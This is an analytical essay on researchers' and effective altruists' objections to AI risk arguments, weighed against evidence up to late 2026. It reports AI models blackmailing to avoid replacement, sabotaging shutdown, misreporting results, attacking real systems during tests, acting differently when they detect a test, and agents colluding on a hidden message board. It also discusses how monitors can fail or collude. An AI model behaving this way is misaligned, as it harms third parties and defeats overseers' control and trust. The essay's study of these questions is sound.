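The strongest correlation in this search was between people saying during the interview that they had changed their mind and telling Gates five to six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs (0.49, among 50 people). It also remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. Gates concluded that asking people whether they have changed their mind is a useful test of whether a conversation mattered. It probably is, but both answers are self-reports to the same interviewer, and Gates seldom asked people who seemed unmoved whether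 they had changed their mind.

Checking results against a separate dataset is better than applying any correction. Gates compared the interviews with someone else's analysis of AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers. In the survey, people in industry and people early in their careers were more worried about AI. The interviews showed no clear difference by sector, and the people who rejected the arguments were, if anything, slightly younger.

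### Tagging them again

Anyone can redo the tagging for the 83 public transcripts, and the project invited people to try. It would be much less work now than in 2022. Researchers have begun using language models to analyze interviews, and MAXQDA has added AI features, though people still disagree about how far to rely on such tools. A model could apply written definitions to all 83 transcripts, and a person could independently tag enough of them to calculate kappa.

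Blinding a model would need some care because the transcripts and published findings have been online for years. Its training data may include both, which could bias its tags toward the published findings. One partial remedy is to show the model only one answer at a time, with the question and whatever Gates had just said.

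## Doubts that general AI will be built

A researcher who thinks nobody will ever build AGI can ignore the rest of the risk argument. Of the 97 interviewees, 21 said only that AGI would never be built, 64 consistently expected it, 9 gave both answers, and 3 gave no answer that fit either position.

That makes 73 people who said at some point that AGI would come, and all but one gave some idea of when. Some gave more than one answer, so the rows below overlap.

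| Answer given at any point | People | Share of the 72 who gave a time frame | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 | 32% | 24% |
| 50 to 200 years | 29 | 40% | 30% |
| More than 200 years | 13 | 18% | 13% |
| A very wide range | 20 | 28% | 21% |
| Never | 30 | – | 31% |

The summary on *Interviews* gives the percentages in the third column, which leave out everyone who said only "never". Fewer than a quarter of the whole group ever suggested that AGI might arrive before about 2072. Thirty people answered only "never", "more than 200 years" or both.

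Those two answers have much the same implication for someone deciding what to work on. For example, *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017) reports that Littman, later one of Gates's interviewees, thought people would probably build machines as smart as humans at some point. But he saw this as very far off and did not think work on long-term AI risk was valuable.

Of the nine people who gave both answers, four named a date more than 200 years away, three said 50 to 200 years, and two said under 50. Gates and Shermohammed had the impression that people who had never thought about AGI before were the most willing to revise an estimate, and that people who firmly said "never" often had a very different view of the world.

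Language researchers were among the most doubtful about early dates. Under both sets of field labels, none of the dozen or so people in language processing were in the group expecting general AI in under 50 years, though the interviews took place less than a year before ChatGPT's release. A few could have mentioned a short date and still been counted in the wide-range group, because of the counting rule for comparing fields. People with shorter timelines tended to have higher h-indices, so enthusiasm among the least experienced does not explain the early dates.

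It is also unclear whether the interviewees meant the same thing by general AI. David Duvenaud told Gates that in 50 years some AGI would be more reliable and useful than the average worker, but that it might need a huge data center to run. The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* did not want to see a CEO AI and was more interested in something "not all that different from an ordinary person". Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to the university's *AGI's ETA*. Someone with that view could answer "never" when asked when AGI will be built and still expect very powerful machines, because no machine would count as AGI.

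### From "not this way" to "never"

The most common reason people gave for "never" was that they couldn't see AGI coming out of current progress in AI. This supports "never" only if nobody will find a better method. Gates had tried to rule out this reasoning by asking whether very general systems would come "regardless of how we get there".

Later evidence about experts' opinions has the same gap. In May 2025 Slashdot excerpted an article reporting that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, thought the methods behind today's technology were unlikely to lead to AGI. The article also quoted Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, who said that current systems predict the next most likely word or pixel, which is very different from what people do. A respondent could agree with both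 claims and still expect AGI in 20 years through other methods.

The neuroscientist, who said "50 plus years" rather than "never", offered several more specific doubts.

One was about the number of steps left. The neuroscientist knew from doing research how much work each small advance takes, saw many steps still to come, and thought "any one of them could go wrong" and limit what current technology can do. If there are 20 such steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. But this assumes that there is only one way to complete each step. If researchers have two independent ways, each with a 95% chance of working, the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to about 95%. The argument depends less on the number of steps than on whether researchers can try again after a failure, and in a field with a lot of money and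 people they usually can.

Another doubt was that researchers don't understand their networks well enough. The neuroscientist said that today's tools break down in obvious places once people push them "beyond the box that they're currently used in". The example was adversarial images, pictures altered slightly so that a network gives a bizarre answer where human vision would not. The neuroscientist took this as a sign that the networks are not doing what their makers think. Few people have a reason to find out, because companies pay for small gains over competitors and most conference papers only show that a method beats its rivals. Six interviewees in the study complained about too much attention to benchmarks or performance. This doubt assumes that engineers will at some point need a theory to go further. That is sometimes true, but people built working steam engines before they had thermodynamics.

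The neuroscientist also expected general intelligence to require embodied agents, systems that perceive, learn and act in the world at the same time. By 2022 the field had produced little of that kind. This doubt holds only if text, images and simulations cannot replace experience of the world, or if a system without a body doesn't count as general.

The last doubts concerned data and hardware. The neuroscientist said that how well a network learns is limited by the size and quality of its data and by how long it trains. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits behave like the units of a neural network, would be one way around these limits. They use less energy and could learn continuously, but they cannot run arbitrary programs, and in 2022 the technology was too new for the neuroscientist to guess when it would be ready. This supports a distant date for general AI only if conventional chips and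 available data reach their limits before it is built.

The neuroscientist acknowledged a possible bias, saying that scaling up without understanding was "not the type of work that I want to be doing". The neuroscientist also suspected bias on the other side, since someone like Elon Musk, who puts a lot of money into a system and keeps seeing results, would naturally be happy with that approach.

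Duvenaud's forecast in February 2022 involved none of these obstacles. Duvenaud said that in "five or 10 years" expensive systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well by human standards. The expense would matter less than it seems, because a developer with one good system could copy its output many times. Economic pressure would then drive down the cost of computing, and another five or ten years later the machines' combined computing would match that of the 10,000 most influential people. Duvenaud called this the single most likely course but said it might take 10 or 20 years longer.

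The neuroscientist questioned whether researchers had the right kind of method, while Duvenaud mostly assumed they did and asked how fast it would get cheaper. Another impressive system would have changed the neuroscientist's view less than Duvenaud's, because the neuroscientist already granted that the results were impressive.

### Expecting AGI without accepting the danger

Expecting AGI was only modestly linked to accepting the two core arguments. Interviewees who accepted an argument nearly always expected AGI too, but many expected AGI without accepting the arguments. Forty interviewees never called the alignment argument valid. Since only 24 of the 97 never said that AGI would come, at least 16 of those 40 must have said it would. By the same subtraction, at least 12 people expected AGI but never accepted the instrumental incentives argument.

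People who expected AGI in under 50 years and people who expected it in over 200 were both more receptive to the alignment argument than those in between. People who gave any definite estimate were more likely to accept both arguments than people who gave a very wide range, only a third of whom did. This may be because people who had already thought about AGI were readier both to name a date and to follow the arguments, but Shermohammed warned that the variation was too large to support many conclusions.

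Disbelief in AGI seems to matter more for what people are willing to do. Of the 21 interviewees who said only "never", just five have a usable answer about their interest in alignment research, and none of the five showed any. The project advised people doing outreach to be ready to explain why the technical problems of present systems may not prevent AGI later, and to bring examples of recent progress, since some interviewees did not know how far the field had come. That advice could address the most common reason for "never", but it would not help with the 16 or more interviewees who already expected AGI and had some other objection.

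### The doubts in late 2026

The interviews loosely defined AGI by human jobs, so the best evidence against the 2022 doubts comes from paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

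This badly weakens the claim that current progress doesn't point toward AGI. In 2022, an interviewee could reasonably regard GPT-3 as a text generator with some odd extra skills. The 2026 systems, which came from the same line of research, complete two-fifths of a varied set of commercial projects to a professional standard. But they still fail at most of the projects, and the index covers only remote work. Concluding that AI will be able to do all human jobs still requires extrapolation, though much less than it did from GPT-3.

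Duvenaud's forecast of "five or 10 years" has held up well. The early end of that range was 2027, and expensive systems that do some intellectual work reasonably well were available before then.

Two forecasting groups now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, reports that all its authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *"I was seriously wrong"* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026). These forecasts deserve less weight than the freelance results because both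 groups already expected such systems within about a decade, and the AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single company.

A test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the doubters more support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

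If AGI needs new ideas, as the neuroscientist believed, the models' failure to find the method is a reason to doubt that AI systems will soon supply those ideas. It is a much weaker reason to think AGI will never come, because people did find the method. It counts mainly against forecasts that AGI will arrive very soon, which rely on AI taking over the research.

Skeptics and developers still agree to a surprising extent about what is missing. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) summarizes January 2026 interviews with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others. The gaps they discussed included continual learning (continuing to learn after training ends), planning over long periods, robustness, and world models, which are internal representations a system can use to predict what will happen. *Unsolved research problems on the road to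 AGI*, written by a skeptic, also lists continual learning and planning, along with learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The essay claims that language models have made no progress on any of these six problems. For planning, at least, this is hard to believe after the freelance results. The essay's example of hierarchical planning is making a sandwich, which includes getting bread, which in turn includes walking to the kitchen. A commercial project also consists of tasks within tasks.

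The freelance results don't settle every doubt about generalization. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan named in advance several results that would count against the view that it does, including significant generalization from games to more open-ended tasks. The freelance projects are open-ended, but the scores alone don't show whether the models transferred skills from quite different tasks or had been trained on similar work. Someone who thinks AI learns a large set of skills inefficiently, and that general intelligence means learning new ones quickly, can therefore accept the 41.3% result and still object.

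Of the neuroscientist's other reasons, the one about hardware looks weakest now, because developers got these results without switching to neuromorphic chips. The doubt about embodiment still mostly holds as a reason to doubt that AI will replace every job. It matters less to the risk argument, which requires only a system that can do intellectual work and act through computers and people. A plateau also remains possible. The neuroscientist suggested in 2022 that the field might be stuck in about ten years, and that time has not passed.

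Developers have gone much further than the neuroscientist expected without fully understanding how their networks work, so a lack of understanding has not stopped progress yet. But if they can build very capable systems that they don't understand, they will also find it harder to check what those systems are pursuing, so the complaint about understanding now strengthens the alignment argument.

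## Objections to the alignment and instrumental incentives arguments

Interviewees who expected AGI could still reject Gates's two arguments. Some thought designers would never build a system with the faults Gates described. Others expected the faults but thought people would fix them or could live with them. Still others raised few objections to either argument but worried more about another danger.

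The table sorts the objections along these lines and ranks them in the order that *Interviews* lists the common reasons for disagreeing with each argument.

| Objection | Argument | Rank or number of people | Response to the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers won't choose such an objective | Alignment | 4th | Denies the mechanism |
| Designers won't choose such a loss function | Instrumental incentives | 1st | Denies the mechanism |
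| Normal development will solve the problem | Alignment | 1st | Expects people to manage it |
| Humans have alignment problems too | Alignment | 2nd | Expects people to manage it |
| Testing will catch the faults | Alignment | 3rd | Expects people to manage it |
| Alignment doesn't have to be perfect | Alignment | 5th | Expects people to manage it |
| Humans or other AI will keep watch | Instrumental incentives | 2nd | Expects people to manage it |
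| Misuse is a bigger problem | Both | 17 people | Turns to another risk |
| Other large-scale risks are worse | Both | 11 people | Turns to another risk |
| Safety work must wait until we know what kind of AGI it is | Both | 7 people | Postpones the question |

The study did not use the categories in the last column, and one person could hold objections of several kinds. The answers counted in the last three rows came from 29 people, some of whom gave more than one. Gates had no standard question comparing misalignment with misuse or other dangers, so the count of 17 includes only people who brought up misuse, and more might have agreed if asked.

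### Choosing a better objective

When Gates described a CEO AI that avoids being shut down, the computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* answered that this was "very dependent on the objective function that you select". The argument's premises are that a system will resist being switched off only if its objective rewards resistance, and that competent designers won't choose such an objective.

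In a 2019 online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued that instrumental incentives would matter only in a fantasy world where people were "smart enough to design super-intelligent machines, yet ridiculously stupid" about how they set the machines up.

Stuart Russell replied with a toy version of the coffee-fetching robot, which is rewarded only for bringing the coffee and can stop people from switching it off. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the chance of being switched off is 10%. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90. If it disables the switch and loses 0.01 for the time and effort, its expected score is 0.99. In general, disabling the switch gives a higher expected score whenever the probability of being switched off is greater than the points lost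 by disabling it, even though the objective is harmless and includes no reward for survival.

The first premise is wrong as it stands, because an objective can make resistance worthwhile without mentioning resistance. But if the designer adds a penalty of 0.20 for disabling the switch, that plan's score drops to 0.79 and the robot leaves the switch alone. To that extent, LeCun and the neuroscientist are right that everything depends on the objective. However, the penalty covers only what the designer thought of. A penalty for tampering with switches would not stop Gates's CEO AI from leaving alarming facts out of its memo.

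In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) stated the argument as a conditional: if very intelligent agents have problematic objectives, they would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans. Many interviewees who called the argument invalid may have accepted this conditional and doubted only that its condition would be met.

A more thorough design would make the system uncertain about what people want, so that it does better by asking them and letting them correct it. Gates described this idea to the Stanford audience but said that research on aligning AI with any humans at all was still at a basic level. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, proposes giving a system no goal except to remain obedient and correctable, since other goals give it reasons to resist. When Wilbin interviewed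 Harms in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the idea, and it had no training runs or benchmarks. Skeptics can therefore cite designs that would avoid the dangerous incentive, but they don't yet have evidence that developers know how to build them.

The objection also assumes that a trained system ends up pursuing the objective its designers chose. This was easy to assume in 2022, when Gates presented alignment mainly as a problem of translating human wishes into mathematics. That problem has eased now that AI systems usually understand instructions in ordinary language, but a system can understand what people want and still do something else.

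In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026). The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

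### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2022, Gates could not offer any real examples of instrumental incentives. Researchers have since produced some in experiments but disagree about what the results mean.

The best-known experiment is the blackmail test in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. When a model read that the company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair, it often threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when they were instructed not to interfere with it. The highest rate of sabotage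 was 97%.

Critics think the prompts caused the models to resist shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argued that the models in an early version of the shutdown experiment had received conflicting instructions, one to finish the tasks and another to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the rates of resistance depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

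The blackmail experiment has a similar weakness, because its scenario left the model few other ways to protect itself. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), said its purpose was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". Researchers with that purpose can still report their results accurately, but a 96% blackmail rate in a scenario built to be vivid is very little evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

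The explanation that the models were only trying to finish their tasks is less reassuring than it sounds, because Russell's robot interferes with its off switch for the same reason. An experiment in which a model overrides a shutdown to complete arithmetic is therefore closer to the original argument than one in which the model seems afraid of dying.

The finding that the behavior disappeared under clear instructions is better evidence for the skeptics, because it suggests that developers can put obedience first, as the neuroscientist expected sensible designers to do. But this removes the danger only if systems also follow the instruction in situations its writers did not foresee. There is reason to doubt that they will always follow it, because in some experiments resistance continued despite an explicit instruction.

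### Expecting to solve it along the way

The most common kind of objection to the alignment argument was that the problem will be solved in the normal course of AI development. The neuroscientist accepted the argument but expressed a similar attitude, saying that people who understand the algorithms have "a duty to stand up to these types of problems if they present themselves".

The objection that people will correct problems as they arise holds only if the problems appear while people can still correct them, developers want to correct them, and the methods that work on today's systems keep working, or lead to better ones, as the systems improve. Gates found this objection confusing and thought the second condition doubtful, given who was building the systems and what their goals were.

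Quintin Pope defended the third condition in a 2023 essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, which responds to one of the best-known people predicting extinction. Pope expected AI to keep advancing quickly but smoothly, as it had before, without making existing alignment techniques useless. He thought new methods would bring new difficulties, but that these would mostly be "ordinary engineering challenges".

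People who worry about the risk now concede a good deal of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger describes most current large language models as pretty well aligned. In 2022 many people would have expected systems this capable to be much harder to control. Hubinger still considers alignment hard and unsolved, which is consistent with his description of current models if the difficult cases are systems more capable than the people checking them.

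*Returning to ARC*, an essay that also considers models attempting a takeover, gives an estimate for the third condition, a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. A skeptic could accept this estimate and cite it in support of normal development, since it implies that the methods will probably last that long. The essay treats a risk of that size as a serious danger because a failure could be impossible to reverse. The two sides here disagree less about what will probably happen than about how much risk is tolerable.

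Confidence in the second condition has weakened. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic considered it unlikely that researchers would understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they would know if they had. Its reasons included weak regulation, competition between companies and the enormous benefits of deploying powerful AI. Aircraft became safer through normal development, but engineers had decades of crashes to learn from, and regulators could ground a model that kept crashing. Someone who expects alignment to be solved the same way has to explain how AI will get comparable time and regulation, or why it doesn't need them.

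### Testing before release

Gates summarized another common answer as developers would "probably test things first and it would turn out fine". People make most dangerous products safe by testing them. This approach depends on the tests revealing the fault, the tests themselves being harmless, and the developer holding back a product that fails.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. This is strong evidence for the skeptics, because a leading company found the kind of fault they said testing would find and gave up a planned release over it. But a single case can't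 show that every developer would do the same if a rival were about to overtake it.

The assumption that testing is harmless has held up much worse. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the environment was real.

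A skeptic can fairly blame the testers for much of this. They told the models to attack things but connected them to the wrong network, and better isolation would have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. But the objection was that people will catch faults before a system can do damage, and here the damage happened during the testing meant to catch them. Mistakes in the test setup also matter more as systems become more capable.

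Tests can also miss a fault if the system behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. If a model had those two rates and recognized nine out of ten tests, testers would see blackmail in about 11% of runs (0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%), about a fifth of the rate in situations it took to be real. This calculation is only an illustration, because what a model says about its situation may not drive its behavior.

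The UK AI Security Institute's October report raises the same difficulty with newer models, which attacked less often than Claude Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. Developers may have improved the models' conduct, the models may have become better at spotting tests, or both. The attack rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Testers can partly get around this by making tests more realistic, examining a network's internal workings, and releasing a system gradually while watching how people use it. The objection is stronger with these methods than with a single test before release. But gradual release means that some testing happens in the real world, which is safe only if people can recover from the first serious failure. The instrumental incentives argument gives a reason to think they might not be able to.

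### Imperfect people and imperfect alignment

Some researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. People disagree, break rules and pursue their own interests, and societies have survived by making laws and dividing power. If AI systems are about as misaligned as people are, society should be able to contain them in similar ways.

Gates gave the Stanford audience another reply besides the usual one that humans are weaker and more alike. Developers have an opportunity to align AI because they design it, which nobody can do with other people, so they have less excuse for accepting a bad result. Possible AI designs also vary much more than human minds, which share a biology and much of their culture.

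A skeptic might answer that the comparison should be with organizations, since no individual runs a country alone. Corporations and governments have different goals from the people they affect, and some are very powerful. But some of them already abuse people, as the neuroscientist complained, so the comparison doesn't support much optimism unless something limits the harm organizations do.

Speaking of regimes that ruin their societies, David Duvenaud told Gates that "the only thing that saves us is that these governments are incompetent", so that eventually things break down and some people get to flourish. Elections, rivals and the need for many people's cooperation also limit governments. But no one can count on a highly intelligent system to be incompetent, and a system that can do all human jobs would also need less human cooperation.

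The objection that alignment doesn't have to be perfect is partly a response to the word "exactly" in the alignment argument, since almost nothing people build does exactly what its designers intended. Such a mismatch can lead to catastrophe only if something makes it grow or prevents people from correcting it. One member of the Stanford audience made a similar distinction about instrumental incentives, typing "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger" in the chat.

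To explain how a small mismatch could matter, Duvenaud says that primates produced humans, who were "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", and that nothing a monkey does now affects the future of monkeys. The analogy shows how much a modest advantage in intelligence can matter. It is weaker on alignment, because primates did not design humans, test them or have any chance to correct them.

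In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the skeptics a clearer standard by arguing that alignment requires robust, reasonable compliance, not a love of humanity. He also argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, but that AI safety will not be solved on its own. He therefore agrees with the interviewees who thought perfection was unnecessary and disagrees with those who expected normal development to solve the problem.

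Compliance is a better standard than perfection because some errors matter much more than others. A system that gives poor investment advice but stops when told to is fairly safe, and less dangerous than one that gives excellent advice but works around restrictions, even if the second makes fewer mistakes overall. Several of the faults reported in 2026 were of the dangerous kind, including GPT-6.1 Astra's difficulty staying within authorized tasks. These faults don't refute the claim that imperfect alignment is enough, but they show that leading models had not yet reliably met even the lower standard of compliance.

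### Keeping watch and keeping the off switch

Other interviewees accepted that a system might have reasons to avoid shutdown but expected humans or other AI systems to prevent it from doing so. Some said that people could always physically stop a machine, or that developers could choose not to tell it that it can be shut down. Gates doubted that withholding this information would work, because a system operating in the real world would notice that machines get switched off.

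Michael Littman, one of Gates's two named interviewees, still expressed confidence in human control three years later. "We're the people, we're in charge here", Littman said on the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute podcast *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025). In Littman's view, programs are just programs. People do have legal authority and own the hardware, but this supports the objection only if the people in charge can see what a program is doing, understand it well enough to object, and act before it is too late.

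Gates thought some human oversight was key but would take more than having a person approve decisions, because a system that reasons better than its overseer could deceive the overseer. The neuroscientist doubted that the overseer would understand the system even if it wasn't deceptive, and said the list of possible problems is very long if a large system is "relatively inscrutable" and runs on limited human feedback.

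Using AI to monitor AI would help with speed and volume. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun argued that a machine built only to neutralize a dangerous superintelligent one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He also noted that intelligence is not the same as power. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one, and people can attack any machine's hardware.

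The claim about specialized machines is plausible for a well-defined contest such as chess, but guarding against a general system is less well defined. A guard system has to recognize harmful plans it has not seen before, which takes some of the same general ability as making them. It also has to be trustworthy. The rogue system's hardware may not be in one place where people can attack it, since software can run on many machines at once.

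Adding a second monitoring system helps only if it catches dangerous actions that the first misses. If two systems each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same actions. Systems trained on similar data by similar methods may well miss the same actions, and they could also cooperate with the system they are supposed to monitor.

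An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that developers can't assume AI agents are isolated from each other. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident makes it harder to assume that many AI agents will act as independent checks, though it doesn't show that AI monitors would side with the systems they monitor, since these agents weren't monitors.

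The skeptics can reply that people found out about the message board, the break-ins and the malicious code, and remained in control afterward. None of these incidents involved a system that people were unable to turn off. They are evidence that oversight works well enough to investigate today's models after the fact. But the instrumental incentives argument concerns systems that would anticipate an investigation, and oversight of those systems has to work before they cause harm.

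### Other dangers and unknown designs

Seventeen interviewees said that misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment. Their concern rests on fewer assumptions than Gates's arguments, because powerful tools increase the harm that ill-intentioned people can do, and such people already exist. The neuroscientist's first worries about AI were surveillance and military targeting, which could harm large numbers of people "in an automated way". Duvenaud was mainly concerned about AI "interfacing with our current control and power structures" and misinforming everyone, and wondered why AI safety people didn't talk more about runaway governments.

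Duvenaud also worried about machines making themselves more powerful, so fearing misuse doesn't mean someone has rejected the other arguments. Misalignment could still be a large danger even if misuse is a larger one. The stronger form of the objection is that successful alignment research could make misuse easier. An AI that does exactly what its owner intends would be very useful to a dictator, and a government with obedient machines would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse orders. Someone who fears this most could reasonably put laws and checks on power ahead of technical work on obedience.

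But misusing AI effectively also requires controlling it. A ruler who relies on AI systems that pursue goals of their own has the same alignment problem as everyone else. The incidents in Anthropic's September report don't fit the description of misuse, since nobody intended the models to attack outside systems. In 2022 a researcher could regard misuse as the only one of the two dangers with real examples, but misalignment now has them too.

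The 11 people who thought other large-scale risks were worse could be right even if both of Gates's arguments are sound, because they were comparing risks. The neuroscientist's examples included nuclear war. Nuclear weapons exist, and a war could start tomorrow, whereas the AI in question did not exist and might never be built. Someone deciding where to spend public money has good reason to prioritize dangers with known causes and remedies.

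The comparison changes for extinction, because a less likely disaster may be more likely to kill everyone if it happens. The risks also overlap. An AGI might start a pandemic, as Gates suggested, and so might a person using a capable AI, so part of the probability that people assign to pandemics or war may already come from AI. The ranking also doesn't show where additional work would do the most good, which depends on how many people already work on each problem.

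Seven people said they would need to know what type of AGI developers were building before they could work out how to make it safe. A related objection was that people can't predict the failures of future systems until they get closer to building them. Gates was quite sympathetic to this. Researchers in the 1950s who worried about alignment would not have known about deep learning, so they could hardly have made much progress. If AGI were 300 years and several changes of method away, Gates thought, it would make sense to wait before getting really worried.

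The objection therefore depends on the doubts about AGI, and it has weakened along with them. The most capable systems in 2026, like those of the past few years, are built around large neural networks trained on text and then trained further to carry out tasks. Researchers can directly study deception, shutdown resistance and recognition of tests in these systems. A new method could still replace this one and make some of their work obsolete, but researchers now have a much better candidate for the kind of system they should be making safe than they had in early 2022.

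## The objections of 22 skeptics within effective altruism

Lukas Trötzmüller's invitation asked readers whether they thought the risk from advanced AI was "small or negligible" and said he wanted to interview effective altruists who believed AI safety "gets too much attention and is overblown". Gates, by contrast, kept AI safety out of the invitation to researchers. Trötzmüller posted his on the movement's Reddit forum, in two Slack channels and in a Facebook group, and later dropped Reddit in favor of Facebook.

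Participants qualified if they doubted that general AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought that effective altruism overrated AI safety.

### Quotations without counts

*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* sorts the answers under 37 headings, with 20 in Part 1 on why the risk seems implausible and 17 in Part 2 on why AI safety might be overrated. Most entries are lightly edited quotations. When someone spoke at length, Trötzmüller sometimes suggested a summary for them to approve. He also printed some of his own questions in brackets, so readers can see when he prompted an objection. After he brought up bribery, for example, one person said that an AI could not bribe its operators because there would always be several of them.

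He deliberately did not count how often each argument came up, so the post shows only that at least one of the 22 people gave each one. Six entries under a heading may come from six people or from one. A commenter asked which arguments were most common and which were people's cruxes, the beliefs that, if changed, would change their conclusion. Another suggested asking worried and skeptical members to rank the arguments and comparing the two lists.

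Sixty percent of the skeptics had spent 50 hours or less on AI safety in their lives, and 55% did not work with AI. The published percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that 20 of the 22 answered these questions, since one person in 22 would be about 4.5%. If so, 12 had spent 50 hours or less and three had spent 150 hours or more.

One commenter thought that people with more exposure would have given better arguments, though a mixed group was useful for planning outreach. A reader concluded in a separate comment that the most rigorous material, such as Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, was not what people shared most. This may explain why one interviewee was tired of being offered short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

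Another commenter suspected that the invitation had biased the sample, for instance by missing people who were very worried about alignment but thought current approaches hopeless. Trötzmüller agreed that the sample was biased in many ways, including by where he recruited and by time zones, and said that nobody should treat it as representative. But his 22 interviewees included some people like that, and quite a few others who were worried about alignment but did not want it to get more resources.

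He had planned to publish statistics on the two entry questions but couldn't separate them, because most people who discussed whether AI safety was overrated kept returning to whether the risk was real.

### Why a hostile AI might still fail

The table groups the 20 headings of Part 1 by the step of the risk argument that each mainly challenges. The grouping is approximate and does not appear in the post.

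| Step under attack | Headings in Part 1, shortened |
|---|---|
| Developers will build AGI | Slow progress; a missing ingredient; no generalization to the real world; limits from neuroscience; limits from training; civilization won't last long enough |
| It will pursue the wrong goals | Alignment is easy; some alignment comes by default |
| It will escape human control | People will use it as a tool and oversee it; it will face strict scrutiny; just switch it off |
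| It could overpower humanity | Intelligence is not influence; no runaway self-improvement; cooperating humans are stronger; limits on power and resources; no body |
| No single step | Many things must go wrong; alignment is impossible; the benefits outweigh the risks; people are not alarmed |

Gates's interviewees said less than Trötzmüller's about whether an AI could overpower humanity, probably because the two arguments they heard ended with the word "dangerous". Trötzmüller asked about extinction, so his interviewees had more reason to explain why an intelligent, hostile AI would still fail to kill everyone.

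**A chaotic world.** One interviewee compared the world to the weather, which forecasters can roughly predict for a day or two but not much further. The interviewee argued that the human world is even more complicated, so an AI could not easily steer it. Another said that outcomes depend mostly on unpredictable factors, which limits how useful intelligence is.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) made this idea precise. Each time the ball hits one of the table's disks, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5^12), enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Better measurement barely helps, because a player who knew the starting position a million times more precisely could predict fewer than nine extra bounces.

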